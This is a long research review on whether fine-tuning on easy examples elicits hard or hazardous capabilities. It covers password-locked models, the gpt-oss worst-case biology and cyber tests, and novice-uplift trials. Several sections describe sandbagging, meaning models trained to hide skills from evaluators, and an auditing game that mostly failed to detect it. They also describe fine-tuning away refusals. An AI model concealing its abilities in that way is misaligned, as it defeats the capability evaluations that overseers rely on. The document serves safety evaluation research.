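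In *Can Large Language Models Always Solve Easy Problems*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) looked at the reverse case, in which a model solves a hard problem but fails an easier version of it. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on 2,500 school maths problems and varied the share of hard ones. Models trained on more hard problems were generally more consistent, meaning that when they solved a hard problem, they were more likely to solve the easier version too. A mix of 80% hard and 20% easy did best. A model can become more consistent without solving any more hard problems, so this result doesn't show that hard training data helps models solve harder problems, though it is sometimes cited as evidence for using such data.

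*Hard Examples Are All You Need* includes a partial exception to its title, since easy problems worked almost as well as hard ones for Llama 3.1 8B, which started from a much lower score than the Qwen3 and Phi-4 models. Reinforcement learning on the easiest tenth of the school maths problems raised Llama's score by 36.5 points, and the hardest tenth raised it by 40.3. The easy problems gave about 91% of the gain from the hard ones, compared with 10 to 40% in the other models, because Llama did not yet solve them every time. The evidence that training on hard problems carries over better to much harder tests is also weak, because it comes from 15 competition problems and the reported improvement was one more problem solved.

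### Models that grade solutions

In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) separated the task of writing solutions from the task of grading them. They called levels 1 to 3 of the MATH benchmark easy and levels 4 and 5 hard. They reasoned that checking a solution is often easier than finding one, so a grader trained only on easy problems might still be useful on hard ones.

They first compared models that write solutions, using 7- and 34-billion-parameter versions of Llemma, an open-weight maths model. Fine-tuning on easy problems alone did nearly as well as fine-tuning on all difficulty levels. With one training set, the larger model scored 24.8% after training on easy problems and 25.6% after training on all levels. With another training set of higher quality, the scores were 32.2% and 35.4%. However, the test included problems from all five levels, so the easy ones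 partly explain why the scores are close.

The researchers trained the graders to judge each step of a solution, the final answer, or both. They then had the writer produce many solutions to each problem and took a vote weighted by the grader's scores. This beat an ordinary majority vote, especially on hard problems. With 1,024 solutions per problem, the 34-billion-parameter model reached 52.5% on the full test. Ordinary majority votes over 256 solutions had reached 43 to 46%.

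Sun and colleagues then used the graders to supply the rewards in reinforcement learning. The best model got 34.0% of the full test right, one point more than the previous best, which had trained on all levels. Most of the improvement came from easy problems:

| Training data | Easy problems, before and after | Hard problems, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| PRM800K | 28.2% → 45.4% | 12.2% → 14.9% |
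| MetaMath | 44.1% → 53.8% | 14.9% → 16.0% |

So the study gives stronger evidence about graders than about what the writer can do alone. A grader trained on easy problems helped pick out good solutions to hard ones, but after reinforcement learning the writer still failed about five in six hard problems. Ordinary fine-tuning on easy MetaMath data gave 14.9% accuracy on hard problems, slightly more than the 13.7% from fine-tuning on all levels, but both scores are low.

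### Drawing out a skill or teaching one

Researchers have argued about whether reinforcement learning teaches a model new skills or only makes existing ones more reliable. Much of the evidence uses pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, while pass@256 gives a rough idea of what the model can do at all, even if only rarely.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that reinforcement learning mostly made existing skill more reliable. On maths problems, the trained models did better on the first attempt, but their base models overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On one benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. Because so many attempts allow lucky guesses, the researchers read the reasoning behind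 the base model's correct answers to the hardest school problems it had solved. For 24 of 25 problems, at least one solution was sound. Distillation, which trains a model on solutions from a stronger one, did extend what a model could solve.

Later experiments found conditions under which reinforcement learning adds to a model's abilities. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) trained small models from scratch on artificial arithmetic problems, so they knew exactly what the training data contained. Pretraining covered problems with 2 to 10 operations. Reinforcement learning on problems with 11 to 14 operations, just beyond that range, raised pass@128 both on problems of that length and on problems with 15 to 20. On problems that pretraining had covered, it raised pass@1 but not pass@128.

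This is a form of easy-to-hard generalization, though the useful training problems were easier than the test problems but still difficult for the model, and within its reach. The model also needed some exposure to the problem's setting during pretraining. When the researchers moved the arithmetic into a new setting, reinforcement learning failed if pretraining included no examples from that setting, or if they made up only 0.1% of the data. With 1%, it worked even on the longest problems. The models had 100 million parameters and were trained only on arithmetic, so the 1% figure is not a threshold for real models.

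*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result with ordinary models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Standard reinforcement learning on maths problems lowered average pass@256 by 0.5 points. Adding a little guidance from a stronger model raised it 9.8 points above the base models. The new skill seems to have depended on this outside help, which fits the earlier finding about distillation.

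In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) argues that the answer to the dispute depends on what the model can do before training. If the model already produces full solutions now and then, training can make them common. Other models may have all the component skills but never combine them, or may lack some of the components, in which case something has to supply them.

Qu tested this with two simple operations on strings of digits. Three small models performed each operation almost perfectly but never solved a held-out problem that combined them, even with 64 attempts. Reinforcement learning alone improved only one of the three models, but after a modest number of worked combinations, it improved all of them a great deal. According to its logs, the model that improved without worked combinations had solved 6 of 2,000 training problems beforehand. This tiny chance of success, which the held-out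 test had missed, was enough for training to build on.

Some of Qu's models scored close to zero when asked to perform one of the operations alone, although they used it correctly inside complete solutions. A low score on a component skill therefore does not prove that the skill is missing, which matters to anyone who tests models for dangerous skills. Qu also acknowledges that scores on the components have not yet predicted the effect of training any better than scores on complete problems.

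These experiments support the idea that training works best on skills a model already has in some form. Even if training only makes those skills more reliable and adds no new ones, that is still a concern. An expert can ask for 100 answers and pick out the good one, but someone without expertise often can't. A model that is right once in 100 attempts may be useless to that person until training makes it right most of the time.

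### Whether the two headline results conflict

The 2024 and 2025 results sound contradictory, but the studies asked different questions.

| Study | Who finds the questions hard | What easy training is up against |
|---|---|---|
| Hase and colleagues | Mostly people | Training on hard questions |
| Kordi and colleagues | Models | No training |
| Ding and colleagues | People or models, depending on the set | Training on a random mix |
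| Sun and colleagues | People | Training on all levels |
| *Hard Examples Are All You Need* | The model in training | Training on hard questions |

Part of the difference comes from how the papers define "hard." If school grade is only weakly related to how difficult a question is for a model, then a set of third-grade questions contains some that are easy for models and some that are very hard. Hase and colleagues may have unintentionally trained and tested on broad mixes of model difficulty. Kordi and colleagues make this point too. When they removed the overlap in difficulty between training and test questions, much of the generalization disappeared.

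How effective easy data appears also depends on the baseline. If a model scores 60% on hard questions with no training, and 60% after training on either easy or hard ones, then easy data works as well as hard data, but neither improves on no training. ARC may be a real case of this, since the newer models gained almost nothing there from training on questions of any difficulty level.

The studies also started with different kinds of models. The main 2024 results came from a base model, and part of its gain came from learning the answer format. All seven models in the 2025 study had already been trained to answer questions, so easy examples had less to draw out. Fine-tuning can also damage a model in ways that ten examples in a prompt cannot. The 2025 study tested models only up to 14 billion parameters, so its results may not hold for much larger ones.

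Both results can therefore be right. But the broad reading of the 2024 paper, that the difficulty of the training examples hardly matters, does not hold. The paper's own results with third-grade science examples were already some evidence against it.

### Which kind of difficulty matters for misuse

Both kinds of difficulty matter. Human difficulty determines how hard training examples are to obtain, because a low-resource adversary can use only material that they can find, write or check, whether or not models find it easy. Model difficulty limits what the training can achieve, since a model gains little from questions it always gets right or never gets right.

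This limits how reassuring the 2025 study is. It trained models on questions that models find easy, but a person without expertise would end up with questions that people find easy. Within a benchmark, the two sets differ considerably, and the second probably includes some questions that models find hard. The study did not test training on such a set, so it cannot show that examples collected by a non-expert are ineffective.

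It does give a reason to doubt that they would work on everything. The 2024 experiment used test questions that were hard for people, but some of those were probably easy for models, so good scores don't show how a model would do on the questions that models find hardest. Settling this would require training models on questions that are easy for people and reporting the results separately for each level of model difficulty, which none of these studies did.

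For now, the worry is strongest for tasks that take people years of training but that a model already gets right some of the time. A few accessible examples could plausibly make the model dependable on those tasks, and a test that allows only one attempt per question could understate the result. The worry is weakest for tasks that the model never gets right, even over many attempts. Reinforcement learning had no correct answers to reinforce in those cases, and the training that did help usually relied on worked solutions or a stronger model, which someone would first have to obtain.

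## Models with deliberately hidden skills

A low score after fine-tuning doesn't show whether the model lacks the skill or the training failed to bring it out. To test an elicitation method, researchers therefore need a model whose true ability they already know.

Researchers can make a model with a hidden skill by training a capable model not to show that skill. Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, point out two ways this can go wrong. The training may destroy the skill, in which case researchers learn little about an elicitation method when it fails. They also learn little from a method's success if a few prompts are enough to bring the skill back.

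In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) built models with deliberately hidden skills because they knew of too few natural cases of failed elicitation for a systematic study. They trained each model to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They treated the model's score with the password as a ceiling and measured how close fine-tuning brought its score without the password to that ceiling.

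### Possessing a skill and exhibiting it

Greenblatt and colleagues distinguish between exhibiting a capability and possessing one. A model exhibits a capability if it gives high-quality responses across a representative set of inputs. It possesses the capability if it does so under some reasonable prompt, one that does not supply the capability itself. For example, a reasonable prompt could ask the model to translate French words as a professional translator would, but could not include a French–English dictionary. A capability is hidden from a developer who does not know which prompt brings it out.

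Under this definition, it is hard to show that a model lacks a capability, because someone may yet find a better prompt. The definition also leaves out abilities that no prompt reveals but a little fine-tuning would. Greenblatt and colleagues acknowledge that people with access to the weights could exploit those abilities too. The definition is therefore too narrow for open-weight models, and so is the test. Because a password is a kind of prompt, password-locked models show how well fine-tuning recovers abilities that a prompt could also reveal, but not how much more fine-tuning could add.

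### How few demonstrations were enough

The experiments covered four tasks and used open-weight models with about 7 billion parameters. Each demonstration paired a problem with a good answer. GPT-4 wrote the answers for code and mathematics, and the other two tasks came with reference answers. The researchers used separate sets of problems to hide the skill, recover it and test the result.

| Task | Problems | Demonstrations needed to recover most of the skill | Best score after fine-tuning |
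|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 3,837 | Often one | Close to the ceiling |
| Competition maths (MATH) | 12,500 | Often one | Close to the ceiling |
| Explaining the mistake in a piece of code | 3,726 | A few, but recovery stalled | Well below the ceiling |
| Multiple-choice questions (MMLU) | 15,439 | A few hundred | Close to the ceiling |

The multiple-choice questions probably needed more demonstrations because each answer is a single letter. A letter is easy to memorise and shows the model much less about how it should respond than a full solution to a maths problem does.

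The shortfall in code criticism seems to have come from the demonstrations. The researchers had used reinforcement learning to raise the hidden skill above the level of the reference critiques, and the locked model could not imitate those critiques well. When the researchers trained it on critiques from the strong model, it came very close to the ceiling.

A result from one demonstration is less surprising if the model only has to work out which of its existing skills to use. Donoway and colleagues give the example of a model asked "What is 2 + 2?", which could correctly reply either "4" or "a simple addition problem". One example shows which kind of answer the questioner wants. In their mathematical version, a learner starts with m equally likely rules, and one example fits only one of them. That example removes log₂ m bits of uncertainty about the rule, or 10 bits if there are 1,024 rules.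 Real examples rarely rule out all but one option, but the calculation shows why a model might need very little data to choose among skills it already has.

The recovery figures are slightly inflated because, for each number of demonstrations, the researchers tried three lengths of training and kept the one with the best average score on the test problems. Evaluators with only a handful of expert answers could not choose this way, because they would have no scored test for comparing the three lengths.

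### Training on one level of difficulty

The test most relevant to the worry about easy examples used the difficulty levels of the MATH benchmark. Greenblatt and colleagues hid a model's skill at every level, then compared fine-tuning it on 512 demonstrations from a single level with fine-tuning it on 512 drawn from all levels. Performance across the levels recovered about equally well in both cases.

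In their 2024 experiment, Hase and colleagues had to infer that their models already had the knowledge to answer the hard questions. Here, researchers could use the password to measure beforehand how many problems the model could solve, so they knew the skill was there for training to recover.

Greenblatt and colleagues did not find the result very surprising, because the maths task had needed so little data. A single demonstration, which can only come from one difficulty level, was often enough to restore most of the model's performance on the whole set.

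They averaged the results over the difficulty levels and did not report what happened when they trained on the easiest problems and tested on the hardest. An average can hide a failure at the hardest level. Suppose a model with the password solves 20% of the problems at the hardest of five levels, and training on easy problems recovers only half of that. The average over all five levels falls by just 2 percentage points, even though half the skill at the hardest level, the most relevant one for expert ability, has not been recovered.

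One password controlled every difficulty level, so the model may have learned a single habit of answering badly. If so, a demonstration of any difficulty that broke the habit would restore performance on both easy and hard problems. To check this, the researchers trained another model with a different password for each level. Training on one level still restored performance on the others.

That check is weakest for difficulty. The separate passwords hid the skill less well, so the model scored higher without them and lower with them, which left less to recover. This especially affected the maths levels, because it is hard to tell which level a problem belongs to. The check worked better with subjects, which are easier to tell apart. Training on one area of MMLU, such as law and business, usually improved performance in the other areas too, though by differing amounts. In a model with hidden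 skills in both code and maths, training on one also helped the other.

Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that the general idea of a true answer may be more prominent in the model than the idea of a true answer in a particular field, such as biology. If so, a demonstration in one field pushes the model towards true answers in every field. Hase and colleagues gave a similar explanation for why school questions helped with college ones.

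The single-habit explanation may also account for the weaker results of Kordi and colleagues. Their models had no deliberately hidden skills, so there was no common obstacle for easy examples to remove. Easy examples should work best when the same obstacle holds a model back at every level of difficulty, and less well when each level requires something new.

### When fine-tuning recovered less

The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. When Greenblatt and colleagues trained the locked model on answers written by Llama 7B, an older and weaker model, it outperformed Llama 7B but often remained far below its own full ability. Adding more of these answers did not close the gap. They note that this weakens the conclusions of Anthropic's 2024 hazard evaluation of Claude 3, which fine-tuned the model on demonstrations from an earlier version of Claude.

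This suggests that a low-resource adversary would do better with easy examples than with bad expert ones. But weak supervision may be less of a handicap than it was in 2024. Finke and colleagues report that Ryd and colleagues (2026) recovered almost all of the hidden performance of password-locked models with help only from a weaker model.

Reinforcement learning can work without demonstrations, as long as something can mark the model's answers. It recovered most of the hidden skill in writing and criticising code. It did worse on mathematics, because the locked model was imitating a model so poor at maths that there were few correct solutions to reward. When the researchers trained a model to produce random text unless it was given the password, there were generally no good answers for reinforcement learning to reward.

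In another experiment, Greenblatt and colleagues left one subject out when hiding the skill, then used that subject for the demonstrations. The model answered badly on that subject too. They describe training on it as not very effective, but in a figure caption they describe it as needing about as many demonstrations as usual. The safest reading is that the omitted subject gave the evaluator no advantage.

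The researchers also worried that skills hidden by fine-tuning might be too easy to recover, so they trained very small models, with 18 million parameters, to apply a series of simple functions to four digits. Some models learned the hidden skill and the password together from the start of training, while others learned the skill first and had it hidden afterwards. Those that learned both together needed two to four times as much data to recover the skill to the same extent, but this was still a small number of demonstrations.

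### Larger models and stronger locks

Hofstätter and colleagues followed up this work in *The Elicitation Game*, using models whose hidden skills were harder to unlock. According to Finke and colleagues' summary, these models resisted prompting on code generation but did not resist fine-tuning. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) report in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* that steering, which changes a model's internal activity as it runs, also failed to unlock these models' skills.

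Taylor and colleagues then tested whether evaluators could detect sandbagging, which means concealing one's true ability. In their game, a red team gave a blue team five models, and the blue team had to identify the two that had hidden skills. The blue team classified one of the five models correctly when it wasn't allowed to train them, and two when it was.

Although the blue team did badly at spotting hidden skills, fine-tuning on one correct demonstration of a task restored the full hidden performance in both locked models. These models had 70 billion parameters, ten times as many as those in the 2024 study. The researchers confirmed the result for a model called Oak after the game, because the team had run out of time to train on computer-security puzzles, the only task on which Oak had a hidden skill.

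Training Oak on one of the computer-security puzzles raised its score on those puzzles by 35 percentage points, while training it on other tasks barely changed that score. The other locked model, Cedar, underperformed on many tasks, and training it on a single graduate-level science answer raised its score on the same puzzles by 17 points. Training the models to stop refusing harmful requests did not recover the hidden skills, and scores on most tasks fell. An evaluator who trains a model on general material, or only removes its refusals, could therefore miss a skill that one relevant example would reveal.

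For each task's demonstration, the blue team picked a problem that the tested model had struggled with and trained the model on a successful answer by the much stronger Claude Opus 4. The experiment shows how few examples can be enough, but not whether an easy example would have worked as well.

Some scores rose for reasons other than recovering hidden skills. Training raised Oak's score on the security puzzles by 35 points, but the password raised it by only 13, so training did more than recover what the red team had hidden. A model with no hidden skill gained 10 points on graduate-level science questions from a single example. Almost every model became nearly perfect at noughts and crosses because the opponent always played the same moves and the model could copy a winning game. The researchers could not reliably tell deliberate hiding from ordinary under-elicitation. They recommend that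 developers investigate training on the task itself, which would address both, before relying on a hazard evaluation.

Models can be made harder to unlock than any of these. Finke and colleagues easily unlocked ordinary password-locked models. One they had built to resist elicitation took much longer, but enough training still unlocked it.

### Whether artificial hiding makes recovery too easy

Researchers trained all the locked models to hide their skills, which may make those skills easier to recover than naturally latent ones. A password-locked model has been trained to give both good and bad answers to the kind of question on the test, so a demonstration may only have to switch it from one learned way of answering to the other. A model that has merely absorbed scattered facts in pretraining may never have combined them into an answer.

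Greenblatt and colleagues write that much more data may be necessary when good answers are less prominent in the model, and that their results are less informative about accidental failures of elicitation than about deliberate sandbagging. In a post on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, Roger and Greenblatt repeat that password-locked models are a poor stand-in for accidental failures. However, they expect one difference to reduce the amount of data needed, since more capable models generally learn from fewer examples.

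On two of the four tasks, fine-tuning on the weak model's poor answers slightly improved the locked model, which suggests that some of the locks were fragile. Those answers contained little that could teach it to do better, so the extra training must have disturbed whatever was suppressing the skill. The improvement was much smaller than the gain from good demonstrations, so it can't explain the main results. In the small models trained on digits, this effect appeared only when the researchers had hidden the skill by fine-tuning, not when they had hidden it from the start.

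Evidence from ordinary models weakens the objection. The models in *Bits That Count* that needed only one example had acquired their abilities in pretraining, and nobody had deliberately hidden those abilities. The models came from several families, and the tasks included arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions and multi-step reasoning. Eliciting an ability took orders of magnitude less information than teaching one to a comparable level. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* also used ordinary pretrained models, and found that training between a few thousand and a few tens of thousands of weights could recover 95% of the gain from full fine-tuning. This shows that a small adjustment to the model can be enough, but it doesn't measure how many examples are needed. In the translation experiment by Zhu and colleagues, however, a dataset of only 32 sentence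 pairs was enough for languages the model knew well.

The objection therefore casts more doubt on the exact numbers than on the overall results. If a naturally latent skill took ten times as many demonstrations as a locked one, a task that needed one demonstration would need ten, which is still very few. Multiple-choice questions would need a few thousand demonstrations instead of a few hundred, and the cost of obtaining correct answers would start to matter.

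Naturally occurring examples of hidden skills are also biased towards skills that are easy to elicit, because researchers can count a skill as latent only after someone has elicited it.

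## OpenAI's worst-case tests of gpt-oss

Unlike the researchers who locked skills behind passwords, a developer about to publish an ordinary model doesn't already know what it can do. The only way to estimate what other people could get out of the model is to try first. OpenAI did this with gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two open-weight models it released in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI trained copies of the model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, then compared them with other models and, in biology, with human experts.

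Developers of earlier open-weight models had usually reported only how often the published version refused unsafe requests.

### The assumed adversary

Wallace and colleagues imagined an adversary with technical expertise, strong infrastructure for reinforcement learning, the ability to collect training data in a hazardous field, and a seven-figure US dollar budget for computing. This adversary could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch but could train it much further. To simulate the adversary, the researchers used the software OpenAI uses to train its own reasoning models.

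A low-resource adversary would have far less money and expertise than OpenAI used in these tests, but a low score would still be evidence against the worry about easy examples. A high score would be less informative, because it wouldn't show whether the money and expertise had been necessary.

The researchers trained gpt-oss to stop refusing requests, after which it complied with nearly all unsafe ones and kept its general abilities. They also gave it extra training in biology or cybersecurity. OpenAI also tracks the danger of AI that speeds up AI research, but Wallace and colleagues judged gpt-oss too far from a dangerous level in that area for extra training to matter.

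The most important comparison was with o3, a closed OpenAI model from earlier in 2025. OpenAI calls a model's biological capability "High" if the model could give novices meaningful help, beyond what they already have, in creating known biological threats. It was already treating ChatGPT Agent, another of its products, as High, but had placed o3 below that threshold. If OpenAI had classified o3 correctly, a modified gpt-oss with less biological capability than o3 would also be below High.

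The researchers also tested three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, to see how much gpt-oss would add to what people could already download. They did not give these models the same adversarial training, so the comparison probably overstates how much of an advance gpt-oss was.

### What the biology training changed

For biology, the researchers trained the model further on material from the field, some of which a novice would probably lack the expertise to assemble.

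Scores rose substantially on many of the tests, partly because the model stopped refusing and partly because it became more capable. The effect of refusals was clearest on a set of long questions about biological threats. The published model scored zero because it refused to answer them, while the modified model scored above the expert baseline. A reader who saw only the published model's score could easily have mistaken its refusals for ignorance.

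| Test | Expert scores | Modified gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|
| Long written answers about biological threats | About 20% | Above the experts |
| Multiple-choice questions on know-how that people rarely write down | 63% for a strong individual, 80% for the experts' most common answers | Between the two |
| ProtocolQA: finding errors in published laboratory protocols | 42% for the median expert, 54% for the main baseline | Below both |
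| TroubleshootingBench: finding errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4% for a strong individual | Below |

A "strong individual" here means an expert at the 80th percentile, so the model's lower score on TroubleshootingBench doesn't show that it was worse than a typical expert. That baseline also comes from only 12 people. ProtocolQA gives firmer evidence of a weakness, because the model scored below the median of 19 scientists with doctorates even though the researchers had aimed part of its training at the skill it tests.

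The modified model also trailed o3 on nearly everything. Wallace and colleagues found it one percentage point ahead of o3 on the multiple-choice questions, but OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports o3 ahead on those too. The paper tested a near-final version of gpt-oss and the model card tested the released one, so a difference this small means little. On four other tests from SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, the modified model did about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with web access.

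Using more computing power at test time did not help. The score stayed flat when the researchers had the model answer each multiple-choice question many times and took the most common answer. So the model's usual answer to the questions it missed was wrong, and its errors were not just occasional slips.

OpenAI had also tried to limit what the model learned. It filtered harmful content from the pretraining data and roughly halved several collections of biology text. To see whether the halving made a difference, the researchers compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model that does about as well on general tests and whose biology data OpenAI had not cut in this way. After both models were trained not to refuse, gpt-oss did about as well in biology as its general ability would predict.

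The two models differ in other ways, so this is weaker evidence than a comparison of two copies trained with and without the cut. Halving a collection is also a mild measure, because a fact that would have appeared twenty times may still appear ten times, which could be enough for a model to learn it. The result gives no reason to think that gpt-oss lacked ordinary biological knowledge, and it can't show how well the effects of more thorough data filtering would last under fine-tuning.

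### How much the verdict depended on one test

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results and concluded that gpt-oss had not reached High in either field, even after this training. METR (2025), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the method during the work. It noted that o3 had beaten the expert baseline on all of OpenAI's four biology tests except ProtocolQA. That test therefore seemed especially important to whether OpenAI would call a model High.

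That relies heavily on 108 questions. METR asked for checks on the test and for training data closer to its content, and OpenAI did both. An earlier version of ProtocolQA had overestimated what models could do, so OpenAI corrected it and retested all the models. At least one outside reviewer also recommended dropping ProtocolQA from the thresholds because it covers real troubleshooting imperfectly. OpenAI declined because removing the test would leave a major gap.

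METR could not find out where OpenAI set the threshold for High. OpenAI had published no clear criteria and described its decision as holistic. When METR raised the matter again, OpenAI said it had preregistered internal thresholds for biology but did not share them. Outsiders can therefore check that the modified model scored below o3, but not how far either model was from the level that would have stopped the release.

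The outside reviewers made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11. OpenAI counts nine of METR's 17 recommendations as adopted, but the entries in METR's table add up to eight. Reviewers could propose only changes that OpenAI could make within 14 business days. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish. METR reports one material edit after OpenAI's review, the removal of a reference to a confidential draft, and says its conclusions did not change.

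OpenAI's threat model also left out cases where someone with no harmful intent retrains the model. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains it heavily for its own purposes and then publishes the new weights. The start-up doesn't match the assumed adversary, but a low-resource adversary could download those weights.

### The cyber test as an easy-to-hard experiment

The biology training used expert material, so it can't show what training on easy examples would have done. The cybersecurity training comes closer to showing this, although Wallace and colleagues do not present it as a test of easy-to-hard generalization.

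OpenAI used capture-the-flag challenges, competition puzzles in which the solver exploits a deliberate weakness in a program or system to recover hidden text. Its in-house cybersecurity expert had sorted challenges into high-school, college and professional levels. The researchers trained gpt-oss on 264 high-school, college and unclassified challenges and kept the professional ones for the final test.

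The cyber-trained model did slightly better on the professional challenges than the original, but the gain was within the margin of error. It scored 3 percentage points below o3, according to the model card.

Hase and colleagues' measure, the Supervision Gap Recovered, can't be calculated here because it requires a score after hard training, and OpenAI never trained a copy on professional challenges. If that training would have added 20 points, then easy training recovered almost none of the available gain. If it would also have added nothing, the ratio is meaningless, and further training of this kind didn't help at any level. The group without an assigned level may have included some hard challenges, which would make the small gain more surprising because the model would have practised on hard material too.

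The scoring may also have hidden some improvement. Wallace and colleagues counted a challenge as solved if the model succeeded at least once in 12 attempts. If a model solves a challenge on 20% of its attempts, and the attempts are independent, its chance of at least one success in 12 is 1 − 0.8¹², or about 93%. If training doubles the success rate to 40%, that chance rises only to 1 − 0.6¹², or nearly 100%. This scoring is therefore better at detecting new abilities than at detecting greater reliability in existing ones. Yue and colleagues found that reinforcement learning often improves reliability in this way.

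To estimate how far repeated attempts alone could take the model, the researchers fitted a curve to its scores:

share solved after k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

Here p is the chance of success on one attempt, and α describes how much a new attempt differs from the last. When α is 1, the attempts are independent. When it is lower, a model that has failed once tends to fail again in the same way. With p at 10%, 12 attempts would solve about 72% of challenges if α were 1, but only about 31% if α were 0.5. By the fitted curve, the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. Wallace and colleagues think a well-resourced group might manage that many on its own machines, but that needing so many would deter anyone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system.

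OpenAI also tried supervised training on a stronger model's successful solutions to the high-school challenges and those without an assigned level. Of the paper's tests, this is the closest to the 2024 experiment, which also gave models correct answers to easier questions. The supervised training brought no improvement. None of the additional methods, including having the model choose among several possible next steps, added more than four points.

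The second part of the cyber test used five simulated computer networks, in which a model has to plan and carry out a whole sequence of actions. Every model, including o3, scored zero without hints. (The paper describes some success with hints, but the model card reports none even then.) These zeros were good evidence that the models of the time could not run an operation on their own, but they reveal little about the effect of the training, because a model could improve and still score zero.

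### What heavy prior training implies

Wallace and colleagues were not surprised by the small gain. Before release, gpt-oss had already undergone extensive reinforcement learning on a broad range of tasks, including general practice at using software tools as an agent. Most of its failures on the cyber tests had little to do with security. It wasted time on slow commands, gave up too early on promising approaches, or guessed. A few hundred puzzles were unlikely to fix problems that remained after much more training.

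They add that most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and from web access. Neither helped on the cyber tasks, because gpt-oss had never refused them and seldom found anything useful online. The part of the biology improvement that came from web access isn't evidence of latent ability, because the model could look up information that may not have been in its weights.

If prior training is the right explanation, the results from older models should count for less. The 2024 experiment relied mainly on a base version of Llama 2, and much of its gain on school maths problems probably came from learning to set out a solution. Developers of modern reasoning models teach them this before release, so ten easy questions can add less, and a test of the model as published will come closer to its best performance.

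This is less reassuring than it sounds, because a developer that draws out an ability before release has already done that work for an adversary. Heavy training raises the score of the model that everyone can download, which narrows the gap between what testers see and what others can get from it.

Another possible explanation is that gpt-oss lacked the skills that professional challenges require, in which case neither easy nor hard examples would have elicited them. OpenAI's results fit both explanations, but the two predict different results for later models. If the skills were missing, a later model that has them might improve when trained on easy examples. If earlier training had already achieved the easy gains, a later model with even more of that training should improve no more than gpt-oss did.

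Prior training also varies by subject. OpenAI trained gpt-oss on coding, mathematics, science and other subjects, and any developer has good reason to train a model on these at length. Developers have no such reason to train it on a hazardous specialty, so it may have more untapped ability there. The locked models of Taylor and colleagues also give reason not to generalise from one null result, since training on a single security puzzle sharply raised one model's score.

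Kaunismaa and colleagues (January 2026) found that training on textbook material improved open models little or not at all on hazardous chemistry tasks, while a costlier source improved them more. This is evidence against the idea that any easy material is enough.

OpenAI's test may still have missed some abilities. Wallace and colleagues say that their training sets were small and incomplete, that their tools were basic, and that further pretraining might have raised scores in fields that depend more on knowledge than on reasoning. The model card calls the competition scores likely lower bounds. Even so, the test is more demanding than measuring a refusal rate, and it makes it fairly unlikely that gpt-oss has a large hidden reserve of cyber skill that a few hundred easier puzzles could release.

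### From benchmark scores to real harm

OpenAI's definition of High concerns what a novice could do with a model's help, but the company's tests measure only how well a model answers well-formed questions from an evaluator. Trials that give AI to novices can show how much of the benchmark performance they are able to get from it.

AI models can substantially improve novices' performance on biology tasks done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 people without biology training problems from eight sets of tests. Some could use several leading AI models, while others had only the internet, and the longest tasks allowed up to 13 hours. Accuracy was about 5% without AI and just over 17% with it. The paper describes this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure appears to be an odds ratio, and the ratio of the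 two accuracies is closer to 3.4.

The eight sets included all four SecureBio tests that Wallace and colleagues reported for gpt-oss. On two of them, the novices with AI outscored experts who had only the internet, by 41% to 31% and 28% to 22%. The comparison favours the novices, though, because the experts were limited to 15 to 30 minutes per question. On a third test, in molecular biology, the experts still scored higher.

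The AI models often did better alone than with a novice in charge. In molecular biology, the best model scored 49% by itself, while the novices using AI scored 25%. People who can't judge an answer may discard a good one or keep a bad one, so they don't get the full benefit of even a capable model.

The sample was small and only partly randomised. Ten people without science backgrounds did all the written and multiple-choice tasks, switching between working with AI and without it. The other 47 mostly did one coding task each. The study also included no laboratory work.

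Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested laboratory work directly. They recruited 153 novices for eight weeks in the summer of 2025 and, without teaching them the techniques, gave them five practical tasks that together model producing a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use only the internet, and half could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including o3, without the usual safety filters.

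Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) finished the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). People with AI were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. At growing cells, 69% of them succeeded, compared with 55% of the others, but that difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

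Only nine people finished, so the trial provides little evidence about whether AI affects completion. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. They calculated that, at the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The result is much better evidence against a huge effect than against a moderate one. An earlier laboratory trial, published by Romero-Severson and colleagues in 2025, was even smaller, with ten participants, and found no statistically significant effect.

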